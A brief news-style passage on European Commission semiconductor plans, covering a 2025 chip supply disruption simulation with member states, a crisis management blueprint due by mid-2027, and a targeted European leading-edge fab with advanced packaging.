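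The Commission held its first simulation of a chip supply disruption with member states in 2025 and plans to publish a crisis management blueprint by the second quarter of 2027. It also wants a European plant that combines leading-edge production with advanced packaging, with pilot production possible between 2030 and 2033.
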